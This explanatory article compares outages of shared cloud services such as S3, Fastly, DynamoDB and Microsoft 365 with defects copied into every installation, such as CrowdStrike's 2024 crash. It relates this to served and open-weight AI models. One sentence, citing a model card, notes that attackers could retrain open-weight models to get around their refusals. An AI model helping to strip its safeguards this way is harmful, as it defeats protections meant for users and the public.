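# Central service outages and defects copied into every installation: how each is contained, and what that means for AI models

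## What separates a shared outage from a defect copied into every installation?

A software fault can reach many people because they all depend on one system that has stopped working, or because each of them has a separate copy of a product with the same mistake in it. The two can look identical at first, with thousands of organisations in trouble on the same morning for the same reason. The repair differs, because one operator can fix a shared system, but a mistake in a million copies has to be removed from each of them.

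A shared service is software that one operator runs and many users reach over a network, such as Amazon S3, the online storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer entered part of a command incorrectly on 28 February 2017 and removed too many servers, and S3 was working normally again a little over four hours later. A replicated defect is a single fault present in every separately installed copy of a product. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to the program that protects its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file crashed the machines that loaded it.

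AWS made a single-point repair, one that an operator makes once and that takes effect for all users. A replicated defect must be repaired in each affected copy. The completion rate, the share of affected copies that have received the remedy, can rise slowly and stop well short of 100%.

### Why the number of copies does not decide it

A cloud service is an enormous number of machines running the same code, so the difference can't simply be that a service is one thing and a product is millions of things. AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what’s next* (2026) reports that S3 runs on tens of millions of hard drives in 123 Availability Zones (groups of data centres) and answers more than 200 million requests a second.

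In some ways such a fleet is harder to change than a single device. On one device, the new version starts only after the old one stops. A fleet has to keep answering requests, so engineers update some of the machines at a time, and the old and new versions must work together for a while. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives an example of how this can fail. Two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and either one closes the connection if no signal arrives in time. An engineer then changes a single number, raising the interval to ten seconds. Servers with the old version don't receive signals from the updated servers in time, so they close those connections, and across a large fleet customers start to lose service.

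The operator does possess the machines, so it can check that an update has succeeded on all of them, which a carmaker cannot do with cars. The engineer who wrote that article once coordinated a change to how a massive number of Amazon's servers communicated, and checked at the end of each phase that the update had succeeded on every server.

*Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a Google outage that falls between the two categories. Google used the same model and version of a networking device across its network. In March 2020 a shift in traffic triggered an undiscovered bug in the device and caused a large regional outage. The defect was replicated, but the faulty devices were all part of Google's own network, so there were no outside owners to notify.

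### Four tests

Four questions separate the two kinds of failure better than counting those affected. The first is whether the fault is on machines that the operator runs or on machines that customers hold. The second is who can change it. A maker can alter a copy after delivery only through an update channel, which some products lack. The third is whether a broken copy can still receive a fix. The update channel often runs on the device that has failed, and a computer that crashes before it connects to the network cannot download the fix. The fourth is whether the owner must act, or at least agree. If so, the repair can be held up by owners who have moved house or never opened the letter about it.

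For AI models, the answers depend on who holds the weights. These are the numbers learned in training, and together with the code that runs them they make up the model. An API-served model stays on servers that its developer or a contracted host controls, and people use it by sending requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. People also make derivative models from it by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another.

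In the table, an endpoint agent is a program, such as CrowdStrike's, that runs on each computer to protect it. An over-the-air update is a software change that a maker sends wirelessly to a device.

| Product | Where the fault sits | Who can change it | Can a broken copy still receive a fix? | Must the owner act or agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Operator's servers | Operator | Yes | No |
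| Endpoint agent | Each customer's computer | Vendor, through its update channel | Only if the computer starts and connects | Not usually, unless the computer will not start |
| Car | Each vehicle | Maker, through a workshop or an over-the-air update | Usually, at a workshop | Usually |
| Phone | Each handset | Maker, while it supports that model | Only if the phone starts and connects | Often, by accepting the update or leaving automatic updates on |
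| API-served model | Servers of the developer or its host | Developer | Yes | No |
| Open-weight model | Each download and its derivatives | Whoever holds the copy | Yes, but only from its holder | Yes |

The two AI rows can describe the same model, because a developer may serve a model itself and also publish the weights. Correcting the model on the developer's own servers then doesn't change the downloaded copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, written for a release of open-weight models, warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to get around their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access.

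Phones and endpoint agents can suddenly go from easy to hard to repair. A phone is nearly as easy to repair as a cloud service while it starts, connects and has a maker that still supports it. If any of those conditions fails, it becomes nearly as hard to repair as an old car. Cloud-tethered software is installed locally but needs a remote service to work, so the local copy can carry a defect, and even a copy without defects stops working when the server does. A live connection may also allow remote disablement, in which the maker switches off or weakens a product that a customer already has.

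### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers worried about identical systems failing together long before cloud computing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of several systems, usually identical ones, because of a shared cause. Suppose a plant has three controllers, any one of which can shut it down, and each fails on one demand in a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion demands. If the failures all come from a bug the controllers share, all three fail together once in a thousand demands, and the two spares add no protection. The NRC lists identical copies of software among the conditions that make redundant systems vulnerable to common-cause failure. It accepts that testing will miss some defects, because all but fairly simple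 digital systems have too many ways to fail. It also distinguishes common-cause failures from cascades, which start with a single random failure and spread. The S3 outage looked more like a cascade, since S3's failure brought down other AWS services.

The standard defence is diversity. In Google's 2020 outage, alternative network backbones kept the most important traffic moving. But diversity in software is hard to achieve. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected programs that people had written independently to one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that result and a recent repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used five coding agents and 23 AI models to produce 48 versions of the same program in three programming languages. They again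 found substantial common failure.

Copies of one AI model share far more than those programs did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a fault in a model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. Cross-checking may not help much either, because, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), several agents built on the same base model can fail on the same input at the same time. This applies to both served and downloaded models. A common cause explains why copies fail together but has little bearing on how hard they are to fix afterwards.

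### Lost availability and wrong behaviour

A faulty system can stop, or it can keep running and do the wrong thing. When a busy service stops, its users notice at once. *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles* (Taylor, 2019) defines an incident as something that affects users badly enough that they notice and care. That definition fits outages well, but it leaves out a storage service that returns a slightly altered file or a language model that fluently states a wrong drug dose. People may rely on either for months without noticing the error. AWS's auditing programs continuously inspect every byte in S3 and start a repair when they find signs of damage, so AWS does not have to wait for customers to report damaged files.

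The NRC draws a similar line between the loss of a safety function and a spurious action, which is one a system takes without a valid demand. In this case, though, the loss is harder to notice than the wrong action. A reactor that shuts itself down for no reason gets attention immediately, while a protection system that can no longer act may show no sign of it until it is needed. So whether anyone is using a function at the time and can tell that it has failed matters more than whether the function is missing or wrong.

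Operators of shared services are better placed to notice that something is wrong. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that a service provider may detect malicious activity sooner than any one customer, because it can compare events across all of them. They were writing about attacks, but the reasoning seems to apply to ordinary faults too. Someone running a single downloaded copy sees one odd result and has nothing to compare it with. The operator's advantage shrinks when wrong output looks like right output, because the operator's logs then look normal too.

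### From detection to full repair

Detection means only that somebody who can respond knows about the fault. Containment means stopping further harm, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. Nelson and colleagues likewise treat it as separate from removing the cause and restoring normal operation. A carmaker that tells owners to park outdoors until it can replace a battery has contained some of the fire risk without repairing anything. Containment can also be crude. Walcer and colleagues recall that Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a risky change unplugged the desktop computer before the change could spread.

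Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. It is probably the most common all-purpose way to limit an outage, according to O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations*, and a large part of its appeal is that engineers can use it before they understand the fault. It is not a full repair, because the old version lacks the new one's intended changes and may contain the same dormant bug.

Sometimes rollback is not possible. Suppose a new version starts compressing data before saving it. The old version cannot read compressed data, so rolling back causes another failure. AWS avoids this by changing data formats in two steps. Engineers first update every server to read both formats, usually wait a few days, and then let the servers write the new one. This works only if they know that every server has finished the first step, and the maker of a separately installed product rarely knows that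 about its customers' copies.

Full repair means removing the fault from every affected copy. The operator of a shared service can take its time over this once a rollback has ended the harm. The maker of a defective product can quickly stop shipping the faulty version, but that protects only future customers.

### A measure of harm

A rough formula puts these pieces together:

*harm = harm per copy per day × number of copies × (days to detection + sum over later days of the share still unfixed)*

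For a shared service, each user counts as one copy. The part in brackets is the exposure, the average number of days a copy keeps doing harm. A contained copy can count as fixed if containment ends the harm. The formula also crudely treats every copy as equally harmful until it is repaired, although people scrap old cars and stop running old models. Daily harm can also differ enormously between cases. An outage takes the whole service away from every user, while a defect in a car might injure one driver in a hundred thousand, so a short outage can easily do more damage than a long-lived defect.

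Exposure is worth calculating separately. In an invented example, someone detects a fault after 1 day, and a central repair then takes 1 hour. Each copy is therefore exposed for 1 + 1/24, or about 1.04 days, nearly all of it before anyone knew about the fault.

Now suppose that the repair has to reach each copy separately, and that 70% of copies eventually get it. Half of those have it within 30 days of detection, half of the remainder within the next 30, and so on, and the count runs for 365 days after detection. The share still unfixed after *t* days is

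*0.30 + 0.70 × 2^(−t/30)*

Over the year, the 30% of copies that never get the fix add 0.30 × 365 = 109.5 days of exposure, averaged over all copies. The copies that get the fix after a delay add about 30 more. With the day before detection, the total is about 141 days per copy, about 135 times the figure for the central service.

Most of those 141 days come from copies that nobody ever fixes, so reducing the share of such copies helps more than fixing the others faster. If the half-life drops from 30 days to 15, the exposure falls only to about 126 days. If the half-life stays at 30 days but the share never fixed drops from 30% to 15%, the exposure falls to about 93 days.

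## How is a failed central service repaired?

A central repair can take an hour or most of a day. The four outages in the table varied widely in length, even though in each one a single operator controlled all the broken machines and customers had nothing to install.

| Outage | Main service working after | Incident over after | Slowest part of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastly, 8 June 2021 | About 1 hour | 2 hours 48 minutes | Finding the setting that triggered the bug |
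| Amazon S3, 28 February 2017 | 4 hours 17 minutes | Later, at a time AWS did not give | Restarting a very large index and checking its data |
| Amazon DynamoDB, 19–20 October 2025 | 2 hours 52 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes | Clearing backlogs in other AWS services |
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026 | 23 hours 50 minutes | About 36 hours | Diagnosing an old defect and writing a patch |

How long a repair takes depends much more on whether the operator can cancel the cause without restarting anything, and on how much work piles up in the meantime, than on the size of the original mistake.

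### A setting that Fastly could switch off

Fastly runs a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of websites' pages and images on servers around the world so that they load quickly. On 12 May 2021 it began installing a new version of its software. The new version had a bug that only a particular customer setting in particular circumstances could trigger, and nobody triggered it for almost four weeks. Then a customer made a valid change to its settings, and 85% of Fastly's network started returning errors.

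Rockwell's *Summary of June 8 outage* gives Fastly's timeline in UTC. The disruption began at 9:47, and the company's monitoring detected it at 9:48. Engineers took another 39 minutes to identify the setting, at 10:27. They disabled it, and services began to recover at 10:36, nine minutes after the diagnosis.

Fastly reported that 95% of its network was normal within 49 minutes. In the timeline, however, services only began to recover at 10:36, 49 minutes after the start, and most were back by 11:00. Perhaps the network recovered a little before the websites that used it. *Inside the Fastly Outage* (Medina, 2021) used outside measurements from the monitoring company ThousandEyes and put the end at about 10:50, so "about an hour" is the safer figure.

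Disabling the setting contained the outage but did not fix the bug. Fastly began installing a permanent fix at 17:25, almost seven hours after services started to recover, so customers were no longer waiting for it.

Some customers switched away from Fastly instead of waiting for it to recover. The New York Times redirected its readers to its own servers in Google's cloud from about 10:30, and nearly all of them could reach the site by 10:40. Reddit, which also used Fastly alone for its main site, stayed down until Fastly recovered. Amazon's shop normally spread its visitors over three CDNs, and by about 10:16 it had stopped sending them to Fastly first. But its pages still contained parts that Fastly delivered, so they kept failing for some visitors until about 10:40. eBay had the same problem because a rival CDN, Akamai, delivered the page, but Fastly delivered some of the parts the page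 needed.

Medina's measurements suggest that all that effort gained the New York Times only about ten minutes. An alternative supplier helps much more in an outage that lasts all day.

### A restart that AWS had not tried for years

The S3 outage began at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, when an engineer investigating a slow billing system mistyped a command. The command was meant to remove a few servers, but it also removed servers that supported two more important parts of S3, the index and the placement system. The index records where every stored object in the region is, and S3 uses it for every request. The placement system finds space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not answer requests in the meantime.

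Entering the command correctly could not undo this, and there was no earlier version to return to. AWS had designed S3 to cope with the loss of many servers, and its engineers routinely removed and replaced them. But they had not fully restarted either system in the larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown massively since then. According to AWS, the restart and the safety checks on the index's data took longer than expected.

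The index also had to recover before the placement system, which depends on it. The index began answering requests at 12:26 p.m. and had fully recovered by 1:18 p.m. Customers could then read and delete files normally, but they could not reliably store new ones until the placement system had recovered at 1:54 p.m.

Restarting machines a few at a time can be slow. During a Microsoft outage in November 2024 that affected Exchange Online and the Teams calendar, Microsoft began manually restarting some unhealthy machines at about 14:00 UTC. ThousandEyes (2024) found that reported errors rose significantly soon afterwards and that more servers had problems. The restarts may not have caused the rise, but they didn't prevent it. At 17:25, Microsoft acknowledged that the restarts were going slowly.

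### One empty record, then a day of backlogs

DynamoDB is AWS's database service, and many other AWS services depend on it. Its 2025 outage started with a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act in an unlucky order.

Computers find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns names into numerical addresses. The right addresses change constantly as AWS adds and removes machines, so AWS had automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan, listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, ran independently in three Availability Zones and put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains what went wrong:

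1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started applying it to DynamoDB's various addresses. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its own old one. It had compared the plans only once, at the start, and that comparison was now out of date.
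4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the old plan that had just come into force, and with it every numerical address for the service.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. AWS ran three Enactors so that the system would keep working if one failed, but this fault could occur only with at least two running.

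The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the record by 2:25 a.m. Customers' computers keep temporary copies of DNS records, so connections to DynamoDB started working again over the next 15 minutes as the bad copies expired.

At that point the single-point repair was complete, but customers still could not start new servers on EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 management program holds a lease on each physical machine, a temporary claim it must renew every few minutes. EC2 places new virtual servers only on machines with a current lease. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases had been running out since the outage began. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to re-establish leases across the region. There were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued them again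 without making progress, a condition called congestive collapse.

A program with no defects can get stuck like this. As a hypothetical example, suppose it can complete 20 leases a second, divides its effort equally among all open attempts, and abandons any attempt after 300 seconds. If it opens attempts for 10,000 machines at once, each attempt needs 500 seconds, so all of them expire and no machine gets a lease. If engineers allow only 2,000 attempts at a time, each batch takes 100 seconds, and all 10,000 machines have leases after 500 seconds.

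AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected management servers, which emptied their queues. Every machine had a lease again by 5:28 a.m.

A second backlog then formed. A new virtual server needs network settings before it can communicate, and the system that distributes those settings had hours of delayed changes to work through. Customers could now start a server, but it might have no working connection. This backlog lasted until 10:36 a.m., and EC2 was not fully normal until 1:50 p.m.

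A simple formula shows why backlogs can outlast the original fault. If all the work that arrives during an outage has to wait, then

*time to clear the backlog = length of the outage × normal load ÷ (capacity − normal load)*

A service that can handle 100 jobs a minute and normally receives 80 needs 12 hours to catch up after a three-hour outage, because it has only 20 jobs a minute of spare capacity to clear three hours' worth of waiting jobs. If it normally received 50 jobs a minute, it would need three hours. Idle servers cost money, so operators have a reason to run close to capacity, which slows recovery. These estimates are rough, because some customers give up and others retry and add to the load. Limiting new requests helps because it leaves more capacity for the queue.

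The 14-hour figure overstates the harm to some customers, because virtual servers already running on EC2 stayed healthy throughout. But AWS did not finish restoring some other customers' clusters on Redshift, its data-analysis service, until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition. Other regions ran the same automation, so they presumably had the same defect, though it had not yet caused trouble there.

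### A replicated defect in Microsoft's own fleet

In November 2026 Microsoft had a copied defect and a central service outage at the same time. Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook, receives its traffic through a fleet of gateway servers. Microsoft (2026), in its final report of 20 November, attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect in these servers. The defect was specific to the configuration that Exchange Online used. The standard version of Windows did not have it, so other Windows machines did not need the patch.

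According to the final report, three conditions together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat and video service had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have disrupted the service without the defect.

Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update that passed its load tests. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) quotes The Register's account of the preliminary report, which explains the defect. Tasks inside a Windows process competed for a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, until the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer servers with more processor cores, but the tests had concentrated on weaker machines.

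When a gateway failed, the service automatically sent that gateway's traffic to others, which then failed for the same reason. Within two hours the defect had appeared across the fleet, and at worst more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. The servers that engineers brought back failed again because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them.

An example with invented numbers shows why restarting alone could not work. Suppose 14 of 100 gateways are out of service and there is enough traffic to keep 80 fully busy. The remaining 86 run at 93% of capacity, which healthy servers can manage. But if the defect makes any server fail above 90%, the first failures push the others further over the limit. Keeping every server below 90% would take 89 gateways, and only 86 are available, so the operator has to reduce the traffic, find more servers or remove the defect.

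The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that engineers rolled back recent updates, but this did not help either because the faulty update was months old. Returning the whole system to its state before July would presumably have removed four months of other changes. Instead, engineers wrote a patch that restored the earlier version of the faulty code and applied it to one group of servers at a time. Microsoft needed about 15 hours after realising it had a serious problem to identify the fault and start installing the patch.

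The outage lasted about 24 hours or about 39, depending on which event counts as its start. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the final report, dates the impact on users from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. But The Straits Times traces the trouble to the rerouting of Teams traffic about 15 hours earlier. Scattered servers failed during those hours, and Microsoft did not recognise the larger problem. Fastly detected its own outage in a minute, probably because most of its network failed at once.

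Service also returned to customers at different times. Redmond (2026) found in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that email began arriving again after nearly 18 hours, about six hours before the official end of the outage. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Outage* that Microsoft was still watching the backlog of messages on the evening of 13 November and had given no estimate for a full resolution. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 4:15 UTC on 14 November.

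The final report explains the outage differently from earlier accounts. It separates the defect from the three conditions that exposed it, whereas the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna had counted the defect among three main factors in a statement covered by *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026). The Register's account of the preliminary report listed only two such conditions, the Teams traffic and a loss of almost 14% of gateway capacity. The Straits Times attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated issue earlier that week, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. Operators choose when to do maintenance, so this version makes the outage look somewhat more avoidable. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026), written after the final report, also lists a containment system that failed.

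The most important correction for users is that some messages never reached their recipients. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) relays this admission from the final report. A patch to the gateways could not deliver those messages, so the senders had to notice and send them again. On 16 November, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) had correctly told readers that they had nothing to fix on their own computers, but it had also told them that their email was not lost.

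### Repair tools that need the broken service

Operators build their tools on their own services, so an outage can disable the tools staff need to respond to it. For two hours during the S3 outage, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard because the console for editing it relied on S3. Staff posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the dashboard instead. AWS later changed the console to run across several regions.

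The same kind of circular dependency slowed the DynamoDB repair. Some of AWS's internal tools needed DynamoDB, so engineers had to get those tools working with temporary measures before they could make further progress. They had done so by 1:15 a.m.

Running a tool in a second region doesn't always help, because the tool may still depend on a system that is failing. During the DynamoDB outage, AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but customers still could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. AWS had designed the site to bypass the system that supplied account information if that system failed to respond successfully. Instead, the system returned invalid responses, which led the site to block legitimate customers. Redshift customers in every region also temporarily lost one way of running queries, because Redshift relied on a sign-in service in Northern Virginia to look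 up users' groups.

An operator can look for dependencies between services before an outage by shutting one service down on purpose and watching what else stops. A diagram of the system is less reliable because whoever drew it may have left some dependencies out.

### Failover that removes healthy machines

Automatic rerouting handles most small failures before anyone notices them. It depends on two conditions: the other machines must be healthy and have spare capacity, and the system must be able to detect which machines have failed. The first condition wasn't met in the Microsoft outage, and the second wasn't met in the AWS DynamoDB outage.

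AWS's load balancers spread requests over many servers and use health checks to decide which ones can take traffic. On the morning of 20 October, new virtual servers were coming into use before their network settings had arrived. Some therefore alternated between failing and passing their checks, although the underlying machines were fine, and the system kept removing them and putting them back. This overloaded the health checks, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, healthy machines came back into use, and the connection errors stopped.

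AWS responded by planning a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. After the 2017 outage, it had similarly changed the tool behind the mistyped command to remove servers more slowly and never take a system below its minimum capacity. Both limits apply whether an engineer or a program makes the mistake. With a limit, however, a system that really has lost many machines will keep sending some requests to failed ones.

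### Dividing a service into cells

AWS's main structural remedy is to divide a service into cells, small partitions that each do the whole job for some of the customers or data. Suppose one index covers a whole region and takes four hours to restart. If engineers split it into 20 equal cells and restart time is proportional to size, a fault in one cell affects 5% of the data and takes 12 minutes to clear. Even if all 20 fail together, engineers can restart them in parallel.

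Cells also make it practical to rehearse a recovery. An operator might take one small cell out of use to see how long a restart takes, but would not shut down the index of a whole region for that. AWS says it uses cells partly because they let teams thoroughly test the recovery of even the largest service. It had already divided parts of S3 into cells by 2017 and planned to divide the index further later that year, but it started that work immediately after the outage.

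How much cells limit the damage depends on what they still share. AWS produced one DNS plan for the whole DynamoDB region because that made capacity much easier to manage, and losing that plan cut off the region's main address. At Fastly, one customer's setting caused errors across most of the network. Cells would have limited that damage only if the setting, or its effects, had stayed inside one cell.

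Identical cells also contain identical bugs. Operators, including Microsoft, usually install a change in a small part of the fleet first and watch for problems. Microsoft's July defect got through anyway because the conditions that triggered it did not arise until November. Containing a defect like that would also have required preventing cells from taking each other's traffic. Customers in a failed cell would then have had no service even when another cell had spare capacity. That is a serious drawback in the far more common case where a single cell fails because of a problem the others don't share.

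## Why did the CrowdStrike repair have to be done machine by machine?

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file 78 minutes after releasing it, but customers were still restoring computers more than five days later. Withdrawing the file centrally protected every computer that had not yet received it. Many customer computers that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so they had to be repaired one by one.

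### A 21st field that nobody had tested

CrowdStrike's security program, the Falcon sensor, runs on each customer's computer and receives both new versions of the program and channel files, which contain only data telling the existing program what to look for. New versions go first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sends out channel files several times a day in response to new methods of attack, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). In July 2024, customers could not delay channel files.

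The crash came from a mismatch between a channel file and the program that read it. In February 2024 CrowdStrike had added a template to the sensor for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. The template works like a form with fixed fields, and the channel file specifies what to look for in each field. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis describes the failure in enough detail to follow it step by step:

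1. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. CrowdStrike tested the template with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look at the missing value. Four releases in March and April also left that field unused, and they worked normally.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new sets of criteria. One of them required something specific in the 21st field.
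4. A checking program had approved the new criteria because it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
5. The sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

An invalid read in an ordinary program usually closes only that program. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid read can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike loads that part early in startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. After a crash, the faulty file was still on the disk, so the sensor loaded it again at the next start.

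A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one to the code on 25 July. It had not tested the new criteria in the sensor itself before releasing them. It had instead relied on a stress test from March, the checking program and the four uneventful releases. Those releases were weak evidence because none had used the broken field.

### A race between the download and the next crash

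CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), an alert to customers from the same day, identifies the faulty version of the file by its 04:09 UTC timestamp and the reverted version by its 05:27 UTC timestamp. A computer that was switched off or disconnected between those times never received the faulty version and needed no repair.

A crashed computer could recover without help if it downloaded the reverted file before it crashed again. But the sensor downloads its own channel files, so the program that needed the correction had to keep running long enough to receive it. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart each computer first, preferably while connected by network cable, because a wired connection starts much faster than Wi-Fi.

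If the computer crashed again, someone had to start it in Safe Mode, a reduced form of Windows, or in the Windows recovery environment. They then had to delete the faulty file from CrowdStrike's folder and restart the computer normally.

Deleting a file takes seconds, but reaching it could take much longer. Many organisations encrypt their disks with Microsoft's BitLocker so that a thief cannot read them, and staff might have to enter a recovery key before they could repair an encrypted computer. A company that kept its keys on a server that had also crashed would have had to repair the server first. Laptops in employees' homes were another difficulty, and CrowdStrike made a video showing remote workers how to do the repair themselves if their IT department told them to.

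If a company had 10,000 crashed computers and a technician needed 15 minutes to repair each one, the repairs would take 2,500 hours of work. Twenty technicians working ten hours a day would need twelve and a half days.

Better tools shortened the work. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft released a tool on 20 July that administrators could put on a USB drive and use to start a broken computer. Someone still had to take the drive to each machine. CrowdStrike introduced automated techniques on 22 July, three days after the crash.

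### How quickly the computers came back

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was much larger than that percentage suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Parametrix, an insurance services company, estimated that Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion, according to CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*.

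According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by the evening of 24 July, US time, and about 99% by the evening of 29 July. Reaching 99% took almost 11 days from the release of the faulty file, about 200 times as long as CrowdStrike took to withdraw it.

These percentages probably make the repair look more complete than it was. They compare the number of sensors online with the number before the update, so they include computers that never crashed. If a quarter of the sensors had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean that 12% of the crashed computers were still offline.

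The figures also cannot show when the last computer recovered. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so a 1% shortfall could be ordinary variation or tens of thousands of machines that nobody had yet repaired.

Even so, 11 days is fast for a defect copied into every installation. Owners have a strong reason to repair a computer that will not start, but much less reason to hurry when a defect leaves the product working.

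### When a distributed repair becomes manual

People have to repair each copy by hand when a defect disables the update channel and the maker has no other way to reach the machines. The CrowdStrike incident provides several tests of this explanation because the same defect affected machines under different conditions.

CrowdStrike could remotely repair computers that had never crashed, even though their sensors contained the same programming mistake as those of the crashed computers. Rolling back the channel file removed the trigger but left the mistake in the sensor. CrowdStrike planned to correct it by 9 August with an ordinary software update. Computers that had never crashed were running and connected, so they could receive the update without anyone starting them in Safe Mode. A crashed computer might need a technician before it could receive any update.

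Administrators could repair a broken virtual server without starting it because its disk was reachable from outside, which a laptop's disk usually is not. They could detach the disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file and put the disk back, or they could restore a copy saved before 04:09. They could do either from a desk or write a program to do it. Microsoft worked with CrowdStrike on a faster method for its own cloud, Azure.

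On 23 July, four days after the crash, CrowdStrike added the faulty file to its cloud list of known harmful files. CrowdStrike said this could automatically rescue some computers that were stuck restarting, if they had a strong network connection. This suggests that the update channel still worked briefly on some machines between crashes, and that a correction sent sooner could reach them the same way.

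The repair method also depended on who controlled the machines. In November 2026, Microsoft's email gateways also kept failing after engineers restarted them, but Microsoft ran all of them and could patch them in groups.

One way to avoid the problem is to keep the previous channel file on each computer, so that the sensor can return to it after three failed starts without downloading anything. But an attacker who could make a computer crash three times could then remove its newest protection. A security company has to take that risk seriously, though a maker of printers or televisions might not have to.

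### A fast channel delivers mistakes just as fast

The faulty file was available for only 78 minutes but crashed about 8.5 million computers. It reached an average of about 109,000 of them a minute. CrowdStrike built its update channel for speed because new attacks spread quickly, but the channel delivers faulty files just as fast.

A correction can be sent as quickly as the faulty update, but it may reach fewer machines. If the faulty update stops computers from connecting, a replacement sent even a minute later can miss every computer that received the first one. The channel used to fix every copy can therefore also damage every copy in a way it can't repair.

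Slowing updates down has a drawback, because it leaves customers unprotected against new attacks for longer. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a CrowdStrike finding that 88% of attacks using publicly released demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's release. A customer who waits two days for every update would lack the new protection during most of those attacks.

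CrowdStrike now releases new channel-file criteria more slowly, sending them to a small group of computers first and checking for crashes and other problems before moving on to larger groups. If it had released the faulty update this way and stopped after a first group containing 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike also lets customers choose when and where to install these updates, so a hospital could install them later on its most critical computers.

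### Did faster patching cause the outages of November 2026?

In November 2026, US officials blamed fast repair for a run of failures. Within a week, Microsoft 365 went down, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, customers of two large banks could not reach their money, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network. Many people suspected an attack, but the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) rejected that explanation.

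Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed outages including the NSA's to security patches for a vulnerability in PHP (Price and Claman, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*, 2026). PHP is a programming language that about 70% of the world's websites depend on. Governments and companies had worked through a night in October to patch PHP flaws found with the help of AI (ABC News, *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability*, 2026). Clayton also said that companies were now patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, 2026).

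The published causes support this for one outage:

| Outage | Published cause | Was it a security patch? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's classified network | Patching of flaws in PHP | Yes |
| Apple's iCloud | A faulty internal update | Unclear |
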